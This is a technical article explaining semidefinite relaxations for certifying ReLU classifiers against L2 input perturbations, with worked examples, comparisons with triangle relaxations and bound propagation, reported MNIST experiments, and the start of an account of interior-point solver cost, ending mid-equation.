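# Semidefinite relaxations for certifying neural networks against L2 perturbations, and their cubic cost

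## Background: proving that a small change of input cannot change the answer

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in some set. A much-studied property is local robustness, which requires a classifier that labels an image correctly to keep that label under any sufficiently small change to the image. Semidefinite relaxation is one technique for proving this. It replaces the network, over which exact optimization is very hard, with a set of constraints on a matrix whose entries represent products of pairs of neuron activations. When the change is measured by its Euclidean length, the resulting proofs are usually much stronger than those of faster methods. But solving for the matrix takes a lot of computation, which grows at least with the cube of the number of neurons.

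### The network and the allowed changes

A feed-forward ReLU network passes an input vector through a stack of layers. Layer k takes the vector xₖ₋₁ from the layer before it, computes the preactivations zₖ = Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ from a weight matrix Wₖ and a bias vector bₖ, and outputs xₖ = max(0, zₖ), entry by entry. The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It is "off" when z is negative, where it returns zero, and "on" when z is positive, where it returns z unchanged. The last layer has no ReLU and returns one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a tiny example with two inputs a and b and three ReLUs, which computes the larger of its inputs:

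max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from a correctly classified input x̂ but receives a different label. To make "slightly" precise, one fixes a set of allowed inputs around x̂. The L2 ball of radius ρ contains every x with ‖x − x̂‖₂ ≤ ρ, where ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length. The L-infinity box of radius ε contains every x whose coordinates each differ from those of x̂ by at most ε. The box limits each pixel separately, but in the ball a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. Radii in the two norms are not comparable. For an image of 784 pixels, a corner of the box with ε = 0.1 lies at Euclidean distance 2.8 from x̂.

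Much of the field works with the box by convention. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), for instance, adopts the L-infinity norm because earlier work on verification did. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, give two reasons to study the ball: it is a natural test of whether a verifier can handle dependence between neurons, and researchers commonly model changes of meaning, as opposed to pixel noise, as L2 perturbations that pass through a generative model. Such a model turns a short vector, the latent code, into an image, so a small change to the code can alter the image in a way that would take large changes to many pixels. Placing the generative model in front of the classifier gives one longer network whose allowed inputs form a ball of codes. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*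 (2020) justifies the ball with a noise model in which each threshold on the likelihood of a latent perturbation corresponds to exactly one Euclidean length, so the perturbations that are at least that likely fill a ball. The first work on certification in latent space, *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020), proved properties along line segments between codes.

### Verification as a minimization

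Let i be the correct class of x̂ and j a wrong one, and write fᵢ(x) and fⱼ(x) for their scores. Verification is the problem

minimize fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) over all x with ‖x − x̂‖₂ ≤ ρ,

once for each wrong class, which makes nine problems per image when there are ten classes. The minimum is the robustness margin against class j. If it is positive for every j, no adversarial example exists within distance ρ. A certificate is a proved lower bound on the margin that is positive for every wrong class.

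Computing the minimum exactly is NP-hard, because ReLU networks can encode logic. Bollig's proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations by "or". If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) equals 0 when all three are 0, and 1 otherwise, so a single ReLU evaluates a clause. A negated variable enters as 1 − r. The sum over k clauses reaches k exactly when the values satisfy all of them. Fractional inputs could also bring the sum to k, even when the clauses can't be satisfied, so the network also computes ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5 for each variable, which is zero only at r = 0 and r = 1. A fast method for deciding whether a network can reach a given output would therefore solve 3SAT fast, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

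*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) extends the result to robustness. Deciding whether a ReLU classifier keeps its label throughout an L-infinity box is co-NP-complete, meaning that finding a counterexample is exactly as hard as 3SAT. The problem is at least this hard for every p-norm ball, including L2, because a few extra ReLU layers in front of the network can map a ball of one shape onto a ball of another. The proof that it is no harder than 3SAT does not extend as easily to L2, because it needs linear constraints and a Euclidean ball has a curved boundary.

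The problem is difficult because each ReLU can be on or off. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and the problem over a box becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) bases its proof on this fact. But the number of on-off patterns to consider can double with every ReLU whose state depends on the perturbation. Exact verifiers search these patterns with integer programming or logic solvers, and the search can be slow. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could take several hours to find the smallest adversarial change for one input of a network with 300 neurons.

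A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if, given unlimited time, it finds a proof or a counterexample in every case. Exact verifiers are both, but their worst-case running time is exponential in the number of ReLUs (Chiu and Zhang, 2023, *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*). Relaxation methods are sound but incomplete. They minimize the same score difference over a larger, simpler set that contains the original feasible set. Enlarging the set cannot raise the minimum, so a positive minimum is a proof. A negative minimum is inconclusive because the network may be vulnerable or the relaxation may be loose.

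Attacks give an upper bound on the robustness margin. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from an allowed input and takes repeated steps that reduce the score difference, moving the input back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. The network attains the score difference that PGD reaches, so the true minimum is no higher. The margin therefore lies between the relaxation's bound and the attack's value. Over a test set, verified accuracy is the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, while the PGD upper bound is the share that the network classifies correctly and PGD fails to break. The true robust accuracy lies between them. The gap is the usual measure of how much a verifier leaves unproved, though a weak attack also widens it.

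### One ReLU at a time

The standard relaxation of a ReLU needs lower and upper limits l and u on its preactivation z. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU is always on and its output x equals z; if u ≤ 0 it is always off and x = 0. Neither case needs relaxing. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and the relaxation replaces the bent graph x = max(0, z) by the triangle around it:

x ≥ 0,  x ≥ z,  x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

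Salman and colleagues credit this triangle relaxation to Ehlers (2017). With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper edge is x ≤ (z + 1)/2. The triangle allows only the true output at z = −1 and z = 1, but at z = 0, where the ReLU returns 0, it allows any value from 0 to 0.5. The triangle is the smallest convex set in the plane of z and x that contains the whole graph, so no convex relaxation of a ReLU considered in isolation can be tighter.

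A linear-programming solver can compute a bound from all the triangles, but it is slow for large networks. Bound propagation is a faster alternative. It bounds each unstable ReLU from above by the upper edge of its triangle and from below by a line, x ≥ αz, where any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. The procedure starts from the score difference, a linear function of the last hidden layer. It substitutes the lower line for each neuron with a positive coefficient and the upper line for each neuron with a negative one. This gives a linear lower bound in terms of the layer before, and the substitution repeats until only the input remains. The minimum of the resulting bound, A·x + c, is A·x̂ + c − ρ‖A‖₂ over the L2 ball and A·x̂ + c − ε‖A‖₁ over the L-infinity box, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The same procedure, run on the layers below, gives the limits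 l and u for each layer. CROWN, a widely used version, picks the slopes by a rule, and its successor α-CROWN improves them by gradient ascent.

Bollig's little network shows both the mechanics and the weakness. Suppose that the score difference of some classifier is 0.8 + max(a, b), and that the inputs a and b range over the disc of radius 1 around the origin. The true minimum is 0.8 − 0.707 = 0.093, at a = b = −0.707, so the classifier is robust. In the formula for the maximum, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b) carry plus signs and take lower lines α(a − b) and βb. ReLU(−b) carries a minus sign and takes its upper line (1 − b)/2, since −b runs from −1 to 1. Together they give

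0.8 + max(a, b) ≥ 0.3 + αa + (β − α + 0.5)b.

With both slopes at zero, the minimum of the right-hand side over the disc is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The best slopes, α = 0.25 and β = 0, raise it to −0.054. That is still negative, so bound propagation fails to certify the classifier, even though no perturbation in the disc changes its answer. No other choice of slopes can help, because minimizing over the exact triangles gives the same −0.054. The bound is loose at a = b = −0.707, where ReLU(−b) is 0.707 but the triangle allows values up to 0.854.

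Bounds for deeper networks loosen further under L2 perturbations because the limits l and u describe a box. Enclosing an n-dimensional ball in a box can weaken a bound by a factor of up to √n.

### The convex relaxation barrier

For a time it was unclear whether fast verifiers were weak because of their shortcuts or because of the triangle relaxation itself. Salman and colleagues settled the question. They first proved that no method in a large family, some built on the relaxed problem and some on its dual, can give a tighter bound than the relaxation that uses the tightest convex set for each nonlinearity separately. For ReLU networks, these sets are the triangles. They then computed this bound, which requires solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron, to get the tightest l and u, before the final programs for the score differences. The computation took more than 22 CPU-years on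 a cluster with 1,000 nodes.

The experiments all used L-infinity perturbations. The figures below are accuracies, converted from error rates, on the MNIST test set of handwritten digits. The networks share one architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. "Greedy" is a fast method in the family, due to Wong and Kolter (2018). The exact solver had an hour per problem. It ran out of time on some images for the networks in the first two rows, but finished on all images for the network in the third.

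| Training | ε | PGD upper bound | Exact solver | Best triangle relaxation | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| On the relaxation's own bound | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

All that computation improved on the greedy method by about ten percentage points in the first two rows and left a gap of more than 45 points to the attack. The exact solver certified many more images before its time ran out, so much of the gap is due to the relaxation rather than the attack. A smaller experiment, on ten MNIST images, compared the largest radius that each method could certify with the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times larger. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex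 relaxation barrier.

The third row limits the scope of the result. Networks trained to have a good relaxed bound end up with one, so the barrier matters mainly for networks that were trained without that goal and are certified afterwards.

The barrier does not apply to all convex relaxations. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) got past it while still treating neurons one at a time, by relaxing each ReLU over the full vector of its inputs instead of over their weighted sum. Its fast algorithm beat the best bound that the triangles allow. Semidefinite methods also get past the barrier, but in a different way. Salman and colleagues observe that the triangles lose correlations between neurons in the same layer because they relax each neuron over its own interval, while a semidefinite relaxation can take those interactions into account. However, neither relaxation is always tighter.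 The triangle can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron and so has no correlations to capture.

Under L2 perturbations the ceiling can be lower still. Chiu and colleagues ran the best triangle relaxation on the first 200 MNIST test images, with the L2 ball as the input set. It certified 9% of the images on a small fully connected network at ρ = 1.0, where the PGD upper bound was 54%. On a small convolutional network at ρ = 0.3, it certified 10%, and the upper bound was 84.5%. Both networks were trained to limit how far they can stretch distances between inputs, which was meant to make them easier to certify.

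### Semidefinite programs and their duals

A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v, or equivalently if none of its eigenvalues is negative. A 2-by-2 symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when both diagonal entries and the determinant are non-negative. The matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) meets this condition, since its determinant is 0.75. A matrix can have only positive entries and still not be positive semidefinite. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has determinant −3, and v = (1, −1) gives vᵀMv = −2.

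Positive semidefiniteness is useful in verification because it constrains products of variables. For any number t, the matrix with rows (1, t) and (t, t²) has determinant zero and is positive semidefinite. If we replace t² with a free variable T, the matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when T ≥ t². This convex condition bounds T only from below, but it replaces the equation T = t², which defines a curve and is awkward to optimize over. Larger matrices do the same for many variables at once, with an entry for the product of every pair.

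A semidefinite program (SDP) minimizes a linear function ⟨C, X⟩ of a symmetric matrix X, subject to linear constraints ⟨Aₖ, X⟩ ≥ bₖ for each k and the condition that X be positive semidefinite. Here ⟨C, X⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of C and X. SDPs generalize linear programs, and like a linear program, an SDP has a dual, a second problem whose feasible points give lower bounds on the minimum of the first.

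A small case shows how. Minimize t, subject to T ≤ 1 and the matrix with rows (1, t) and (t, T) being positive semidefinite. Because t² ≤ T ≤ 1, the answer is −1. Someone who did not know the answer could pick any λ > 0 and apply the definition with v = (1, λ), which gives 1 + 2λt + λ²T ≥ 0. With T ≤ 1 it follows that

t ≥ −(λ + 1/λ)/2.

At λ = 2 the bound is −1.25, and at λ = 1 it is −1, which is the exact answer. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the tightest bound, and every λ tried along the way gives a valid one.

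The general argument is just as short. Choose a multiplier yₖ ≥ 0 for each constraint and set S = C − Σ yₖAₖ. For every feasible X,

⟨C, X⟩ = Σ yₖ⟨Aₖ, X⟩ + ⟨S, X⟩ ≥ Σ yₖbₖ + ⟨S, X⟩.

If S is positive semidefinite, the multipliers are dual feasible. The last term is then non-negative, because the entrywise product of two positive semidefinite matrices has a non-negative sum, so Σ yₖbₖ is a lower bound on the SDP's optimum. That optimum is itself a lower bound on the network's true margin. A solver that stops early with feasible but poor multipliers therefore still gives a sound certificate whenever Σ yₖbₖ is positive. An unfinished X gives no certificate, because even a feasible X only bounds the SDP's optimum from above.

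Chiu and Zhang use a version that also works when the multipliers leave S not quite positive semidefinite. If the diagonal entries of X sum to at most R² and the smallest eigenvalue of S is negative, then ⟨S, X⟩ is at least R² times that eigenvalue. Subtracting R² times the eigenvalue's absolute value from the bound corrects for this. Any non-negative multipliers then give a valid bound after one eigenvalue computation.

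## 2018: the relaxation and its matrix of neuron pairs

A group at Stanford University published two semidefinite relaxations of ReLU networks in 2018. The first bounds how steeply a network's scores can change and holds only for networks with one hidden layer. The second represents the neurons themselves and works at any depth. Much later research on SDP verification has tried to solve the second relaxation faster or to reuse its constraints in methods that need less computation.

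### A bound on the gradient

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) bounds how much a perturbation can change the margin f(x), the score of the correct class minus that of a wrong one. The change in f from x̂ to another allowed input is the line integral of ∇f along the segment between them. If no coordinate moves by more than ε, this change is at most ε times the largest value of ‖∇f‖₁ in the box of allowed inputs. Subtracting that amount from f(x̂) gives a lower bound on the margin throughout the box.

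With one hidden layer and no biases, f(x) = vᵀReLU(Wx), where v holds the differences between the two classes' output weights. The gradient is Wᵀdiag(v)s. Here diag(v) is the matrix with v on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and s lists the slope of each ReLU, which is 0 if the ReLU is off and 1 if it is on. Raghunathan and colleagues let each entry of s take any value from 0 to 1, whether or not some nearby input produces that pattern. They also express the sum of absolute values as a maximum over another vector t, with entries between −1 and 1. The problem is then to maximize

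tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s

over s and t. It resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard task of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Goemans and Williamson had published a celebrated semidefinite relaxation of MAXCUT in 1995, and Raghunathan and colleagues adapted it. They rescale s so that its entries also run from −1 to 1, and stack 1, t and s into one vector y. Then they replace the matrix of products yyᵀ by any positive semidefinite matrix whose diagonal entries are at most 1.

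This SDP depends on the network's weights but not on the image. A classifier with ten classes therefore needs 45 solutions, one for each pair of classes, which can be reused for every image. For a network with 500 hidden ReLUs, each solution took about ten minutes with the solver SeDuMi. The dual only requires the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which can be computed quickly enough to use during training, so the group also trained a network to have a good certificate. On the MNIST test set, with L-infinity perturbations of 0.1, its verified accuracy was 65%, and PGD attacks gave an upper bound of 84% on its accuracy under attack.

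On networks trained in other ways, the certificate was often far from what attacks could achieve. Because s can be any pattern, the bound must cover the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, including regions that contain no digits. For L2 perturbations, the relevant quantity is the gradient's Euclidean length, and Raghunathan and colleagues credit Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) with an efficient way to bound it.

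### From the ReLU to a matrix of products

The later relaxation has no gradient in it. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, begin with the observation that x = max(0, z) holds exactly when

x ≥ 0,  x ≥ z,  x(x − z) = 0.

The equation forces x to equal either 0 or z, and the two inequalities leave only the larger. If z = −1, the candidates are 0 and −1, and x ≥ 0 rules out −1. If z = 2, the candidates are 0 and 2, and x ≥ z rules out 0. These constraints describe the ReLU without separate cases, using at most products of two variables. The verification problem is still NP-hard in this form, because only the notation has changed.

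The next step gives each product a variable of its own. Stack the constant 1, the input x₀ and the outputs x₁, …, x_L of all hidden layers into one long vector v, and let X = vvᵀ. Each entry of X is the product of two entries of v. The first row contains the neurons' own values, because it multiplies them by 1, and the diagonal contains their squares. Write Xⱼₖ for the block of products between layers j and k. The ReLU constraints for layer k become

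xₖ ≥ 0,  xₖ ≥ Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ,  diag(Xₖₖ) = diag(WₖXₖ₋₁,ₖ) + bₖ ⊙ xₖ,

where diag of a matrix is the list of its diagonal entries and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. All of these are linear in the entries of X. So is the score difference, which depends only on x_L.

The remaining constraint is that X must be a matrix of products. A symmetric matrix has the form vvᵀ, with 1 as the first entry of v, exactly when it is positive semidefinite, has 1 in its top left corner and has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. The relaxation drops the rank condition, which is the only non-convex part. The result is an SDP whose variable X is the coupling matrix. Any input passed through the real network gives a feasible X, so the SDP's minimum cannot exceed the true margin. If the minimizing matrix has rank one, the SDP's minimum equals the true margin, and the first row of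 the matrix contains a worst-case input.

Many entries of X, such as the product of two different neurons in the same layer, appear in no linear constraint. These neurons still restrict each other, because each has a row of products with the layer below, and only some combinations of rows can occur together in a positive semidefinite matrix.

### The ball as one constraint

The set of allowed inputs enters through the block X₀₀. For a box, each coordinate satisfies lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, which is the same as (xᵢ − lᵢ)(xᵢ − uᵢ) ≤ 0. In terms of the matrix this reads

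(X₀₀)ᵢᵢ ≤ (lᵢ + uᵢ)xᵢ − lᵢuᵢ,

once for each coordinate, or 784 times for an MNIST image. For the L2 ball, expanding ‖x₀ − x̂‖² ≤ ρ² gives the sum of the squared coordinates, minus 2x̂·x₀, plus ‖x̂‖². The squares sit on the diagonal of X₀₀, and their sum is its trace. The whole ball therefore becomes a single linear constraint:

tr(X₀₀) − 2x̂·x₀ + ‖x̂‖² ≤ ρ².

The L2 constraint involves all the pixels at once, unlike the box constraints. Raghunathan and colleagues worked with boxes and remarked that L2 perturbations fit the same framework. Chiu and Zhang use the trace form and, for images, also require every pixel to stay between 0 and 1.

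### Entries as dot products

A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the dot products of some collection of vectors. Each feasible matrix X therefore corresponds to a collection with one vector for each neuron and one more, **e**, for the constant 1. The top left entry of X is 1, so **e** is a unit vector. A neuron's value is the projection of its vector onto **e**, and the neuron's diagonal entry in X is the squared length of that vector.

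In an arrangement that comes from a real input, every vector is a multiple of **e**. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) explains that this is the rank-one condition in geometric form. All of the relaxation's looseness comes from allowing the vectors to tilt away from **e**.

For one ReLU, the equation x² = xz becomes ‖**x**‖² = **x**·**z**, so **x** is perpendicular to **z** − **x**. The tip of **x** then lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to the tip of **z**, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. This sphere has its centre at **z**/2 and radius ‖**z**‖/2, so the largest value that the output x can take is

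(z + ‖**z**‖)/2.

The ReLU equals (z + |z|)/2. The relaxation's upper limit is (z + ‖**z**‖)/2, which equals the ReLU only if **z** lies along the axis of **e**. For example, if **z** has length 1 and is at right angles to **e**, then z = 0 and the ReLU returns 0, but the relaxation allows outputs up to 0.5. Zhang replaces the equation with the inequality ‖**x**‖² ≤ **x**·**z**, which fills in the sphere. The conditions x ≥ 0 and x ≥ z then cut the solid ball down to a spherical cap.

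The input constraints also have a simple form in this picture. The box requires ‖**x**ᵢ − x̂ᵢ**e**‖ ≤ ε for each pixel i, so every pixel's vector may tilt by up to ε. The L2 ball requires

Σᵢ ‖**x**ᵢ − x̂ᵢ**e**‖² ≤ ρ².

Real changes to the pixels and fictitious tilts both count towards the same total.

### Two neurons, worked in full

Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons:

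p = ReLU(a + b),  q = ReLU(a − b).

The inputs range over the disc a² + b² ≤ ρ², and the task is to find the largest value of p + q. For example, a classifier whose score difference is 2.2ρ − p − q is robust if p + q never reaches 2.2ρ.

The true maximum is 2ρ. When both neurons are on, p + q = 2a, which is largest at a = ρ and b = 0. When only one is on, the sum is a + b or a − b, and neither exceeds √2ρ.

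The triangle relaxation needs limits for the preactivations a + b and a − b. Over the disc, both run from −√2ρ to √2ρ. The upper edges of the triangles are

p ≤ (a + b + √2ρ)/2,  q ≤ (a − b + √2ρ)/2,

and adding them gives p + q ≤ a + √2ρ. Since a can be as large as ρ, the bound is (1 + √2)ρ, or about 2.41ρ. It is attained at a = ρ, b = 0, where each ReLU returns ρ but its triangle allows 1.21ρ. With this bound the classifier gets no certificate, because 2.2ρ − 2.41ρ is negative.

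In the SDP, **p** satisfies ‖**p**‖² = **p**·(**a** + **b**). A dot product is at most the product of the lengths, so ‖**p**‖ ≤ ‖**a** + **b**‖, and likewise ‖**q**‖ ≤ ‖**a** − **b**‖. Hence

‖**p**‖² + ‖**q**‖² ≤ ‖**a** + **b**‖² + ‖**a** − **b**‖² = 2(‖**a**‖² + ‖**b**‖²) ≤ 2ρ².

The values p and q are projections of these vectors, so their squares also sum to at most 2ρ², which implies that p + q is at most 2ρ. The SDP's bound is therefore 2ρ, which is the true maximum and is enough to certify the classifier. The point p = q = 1.21ρ, which the triangles allowed, is infeasible for the SDP because p² + q² would be 2.91ρ².

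The proof also has a form that anyone can check by multiplying out. If p² = p(a + b) and q² = q(a − b), then

2ρ(2ρ − p − q) = (p − ρ)² + (q − ρ)² + (a + b − p)² + (a − b − q)² + 2(ρ² − a² − b²).

The squares are non-negative, and so is the last term for inputs in the disc, so p + q cannot exceed 2ρ. This is a dual certificate of the kind described in the background. Each square corresponds to uᵀXu for some fixed vector u, so it is non-negative for every positive semidefinite X, including matrices that no input produces.

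Raghunathan and colleagues use the same two neurons as an illustration, but with inputs in a square, |a| ≤ ε and |b| ≤ ε. The SDP still does better than the triangles there, but it is no longer exact:

| Allowed inputs | True maximum | SDP | Triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc of radius ρ | 2ρ | 2ρ | 2.41ρ |
| Square from −ε to ε | 2ε | 2.41ε | 3ε |

In the square, **a** can point along **e** with its full length ε while **b** has length ε and is perpendicular to **e**. The vectors **a** + **b** and **a** − **b** then have length √2ε but projections onto **e** of only ε, and each output can reach (1 + √2)ε/2. In the disc, if **a** points along **e** with its full length ρ, **b** must be zero, so **a** + **b** and **a** − **b** cannot tilt away from **e**.

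### One ReLU alone, and many together

No convex relaxation beats the triangle for a single ReLU in isolation, and the SDP usually falls short of it. Take a preactivation z with limits l < 0 < u. The SDP's constraint on its square gives ‖**z**‖² ≤ (l + u)z − lu, so the largest output is

(z + √((l + u)z − lu))/2.

This curve meets the triangle's upper edge at z = l and z = u and lies above it in between, except when l = −u, where the two coincide. With l = −1 and u = 3, for example, the triangle allows an output of up to 0.75 at z = 0, and the SDP allows up to 0.87. The SDP is tighter only when several neurons share inputs, because the triangles then permit combinations of outputs that no single arrangement of vectors can produce.

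Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this advantage can grow with the size of the network. Their result concerns one hidden layer of m ReLUs with d inputs and no biases. Each weight is +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The inputs range over the L-infinity box of radius 1 around zero, and the quantity to maximize is the sum of all m outputs. The triangle relaxation's bound is always at least md/2. The SDP's bound is at most

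γ(m√d + d√m)

with probability at least 1 − exp(−(d + m)), where γ is a constant that does not depend on m or d. If m = d, the triangle bound grows like d² and the SDP bound like d√d, so the gap between them grows like the square root of the dimension.

The proof for the triangles uses only the input zero, where every preactivation is 0. Each preactivation has limits −d and d, so its triangle allows an output of d/2. The proof for the SDP extends the argument from the two-neuron example. Let ‖W‖₂ be the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The squared lengths of the output vectors sum to at most ‖W‖₂² times the sum for the input vectors, which is at most d. A sum of m numbers is at most √m times the square root of the sum of their squares, so the SDP's bound is at most √(md)·‖W‖₂. For random signs, ‖W‖₂ is very likely at most a constant times √m + √d.

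The same steps work for an L2 ball of radius ρ around zero. The preactivation limits are then ±ρ√d. The triangle bound is therefore at least ρm√d/2, while the SDP bound is at most ρ√m·‖W‖₂. With m = d, the gap again grows like √d.

The theorem's assumptions favour the SDP. The input region is centred on zero, so every ReLU is unstable and its input can go equally far above and below zero. The outputs are summed with positive weights, so only the upper edge of each triangle matters. In a trained classifier, many ReLUs may stay on or stay off near a typical image, and the score difference gives some neurons positive weights and others negative ones. The theorem proves that a large gap is possible, but the gap on a trained network has to be measured by experiment.

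### Deeper networks need preactivation bounds

With several hidden layers, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so tilt can accumulate. The L2 ball constrains tilt only at the input. Ignoring biases, the sum of squared lengths can grow by a factor of ‖Wₖ‖₂² at layer k, even if no allowed input makes the neurons nearly that large.

Preactivation bounds limit this growth. They imply limits l and u on each hidden neuron's output x, so the SDP can require the neuron's diagonal entry to be at most (l + u)x − lu, the same constraint it uses for a box at the input. This confines the vector **x** to a ball of radius (u − l)/2 centred on the axis of **e**, so narrow limits leave little room for tilt. Raghunathan and colleagues computed the limits by interval arithmetic, which propagates a lower and an upper value for each neuron through the layers and ignores all dependence between neurons.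 These limits are crude, but when the group removed the constraints on hidden layers, the SDP left more than 90% of the images uncertified.

Chiu and Zhang measured the effect of adding limits from the best triangle relaxation to a low-rank version of the SDP under L2 perturbations. They tested 1,000 MNIST images on networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. On a network with ordinary training at ρ = 0.5, the SDP certified 534 images without the limits and 696 with them, while PGD failed to break 732. On an adversarially trained network at ρ = 1.0, the limits raised the number certified only from 757 to 762, while PGD failed to break 774.

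Preactivation bounds matter more in deeper networks. Chiu and Zhang also compared average margin bounds on adversarially trained networks with four, six and nine hidden layers of 100 neurons. Without preactivation bounds, the SDP became loose at six layers and fell behind the best triangle relaxation at nine. With them, it stayed well ahead at all three depths. Both methods used the same preactivation bounds in this comparison, so the lead must come from the SDP treating the neurons jointly.

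The SDP could in principle compute tighter limits itself, but this would take two further SDPs for every hidden neuron. Chiu and Zhang judged that to be too much computation even for small and medium-sized networks. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, still list this computation among the obstacles to using SDPs on deep networks. In practice, a weaker method supplies the limits, and the quality of the SDP's bound depends on them.

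### The first experiments

Raghunathan and colleagues tested their relaxation on three fully connected MNIST classifiers, none of which had been trained for it. Two had a single hidden layer of 500 ReLUs. One of these came from their earlier paper and was trained on the gradient bound, while Wong and Kolter had trained the other on a bound based on the triangle relaxation. The third network had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 ReLUs. It was adversarially trained against PGD to make it robust, but not to make it easy to certify.

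Every method was evaluated on the same 1,000 random test images, with L-infinity perturbations of 0.1. The table gives verified accuracies, converted from error rates.

| Training of the network | PGD upper bound | SDP | Triangle relaxation | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the gradient bound | 85% | 80% | 3% | 65% |
| On a triangle-based bound | 82% | 80% | 78% | 7% |
| On PGD examples | 91% | 82% | 0% | Does not apply |

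The triangle relaxation and the gradient bound each did well only on the network trained for it. The SDP came within nine percentage points of the attack on all three networks and beat the other two bounds on their own networks. The share of unstable neurons helps explain the triangle relaxation's results. On a typical image, about 20% of the hidden ReLUs could switch state in Wong and Kolter's network, compared with 75% in the network trained on the gradient bound.

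The zero in the last row makes the triangle relaxation look weaker than it is. To keep the comparison fair, the group gave it the same interval-arithmetic limits as the SDP, which widen quickly from layer to layer. Salman and colleagues certified 38% with the triangle relaxation on a different adversarially trained network at the same ε, but this required the tightest possible limits.

Some of the images that the SDP failed to certify may not be robust, and a stronger attack than PGD might have broken them. After the PGD attack, the correct class still led by an average of 4.5 on certified images, but by only 1.2 on uncertified images that had survived.

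Exact verification was also improving, and was already a better choice than the SDP for some small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) either proved robustness or found an adversarial example for every MNIST test image on one adversarially trained, fully connected network at ε = 0.1. The robust accuracy was 90.26%, and the test set took about ten hours on eight CPUs, or 3.7 seconds per image. But on the network trained on the gradient bound, the same method certified only 70%, ten points less than the SDP.

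With the commercial solver MOSEK on a four-core CPU, the SDP took about 25 minutes per image, compared with five minutes for the triangle relaxation. At that rate, 1,000 images would take more than two weeks. Off-the-shelf solvers could not handle convolutional networks, although the relaxation applies to them in principle.

These run times are out of date. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) solved the same relaxation for convolutional networks with a specialized method. For L2 perturbations on larger networks, the bound-propagation methods that Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025 have replaced the full SDP, which remains too computationally demanding above about 10,000 neurons.

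## Where the cubic cost comes from

Papers on SDP verification differ on how its time and memory grow with n, the number of rows in the coupling matrix. This is close to the number of neurons, counting the inputs. Some papers give a total time of order n³, some give n³ for each solver step, and others give n⁶ time with n⁴ memory. The figures differ mostly because the papers assume different numbers of constraints, m. The time and memory needed for each step of an interior-point method, the standard way to solve an SDP accurately, depend on both n and m.

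### One interior-point step

An interior-point method adds a penalty, −μ log det X, to the objective to keep X away from the boundary of the set of positive semidefinite matrices, where at least one eigenvalue is zero. The determinant is also zero there, so the penalty grows without limit as X approaches the boundary. The penalized objective has a different minimizer for each μ > 0. As μ shrinks toward zero, these minimizers trace a curve called the central path, which leads to a solution of the SDP.

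The small SDP from the background section shows the path. Fix T at 1 and minimize t over positive semidefinite matrices with rows (1, t) and (t, 1). The answer is −1. The determinant is 1 − t², so the penalized objective is t − μ log(1 − t²), and its minimizer is

t = μ − √(1 + μ²).

This gives −0.414 at μ = 1, −0.905 at μ = 0.1 and −0.990 at μ = 0.01. Each point on the path also has dual multipliers, which give a lower bound exactly 2μ below the point's value, so the bound at μ = 0.1 is −1.105. For an n-by-n matrix the gap is nμ, as Monteiro explains in the survey *First- and second-order methods for semidefinite programming*.

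The solver only follows the path approximately. At each step it lowers μ, replaces the equations that define the path by linear ones, and moves towards their solution. It must find a change ΔX in the matrix and a change Δyₖ in each multiplier. In a widely used version, these satisfy

ΔX = R + Σₖ Δyₖ GAₖG,

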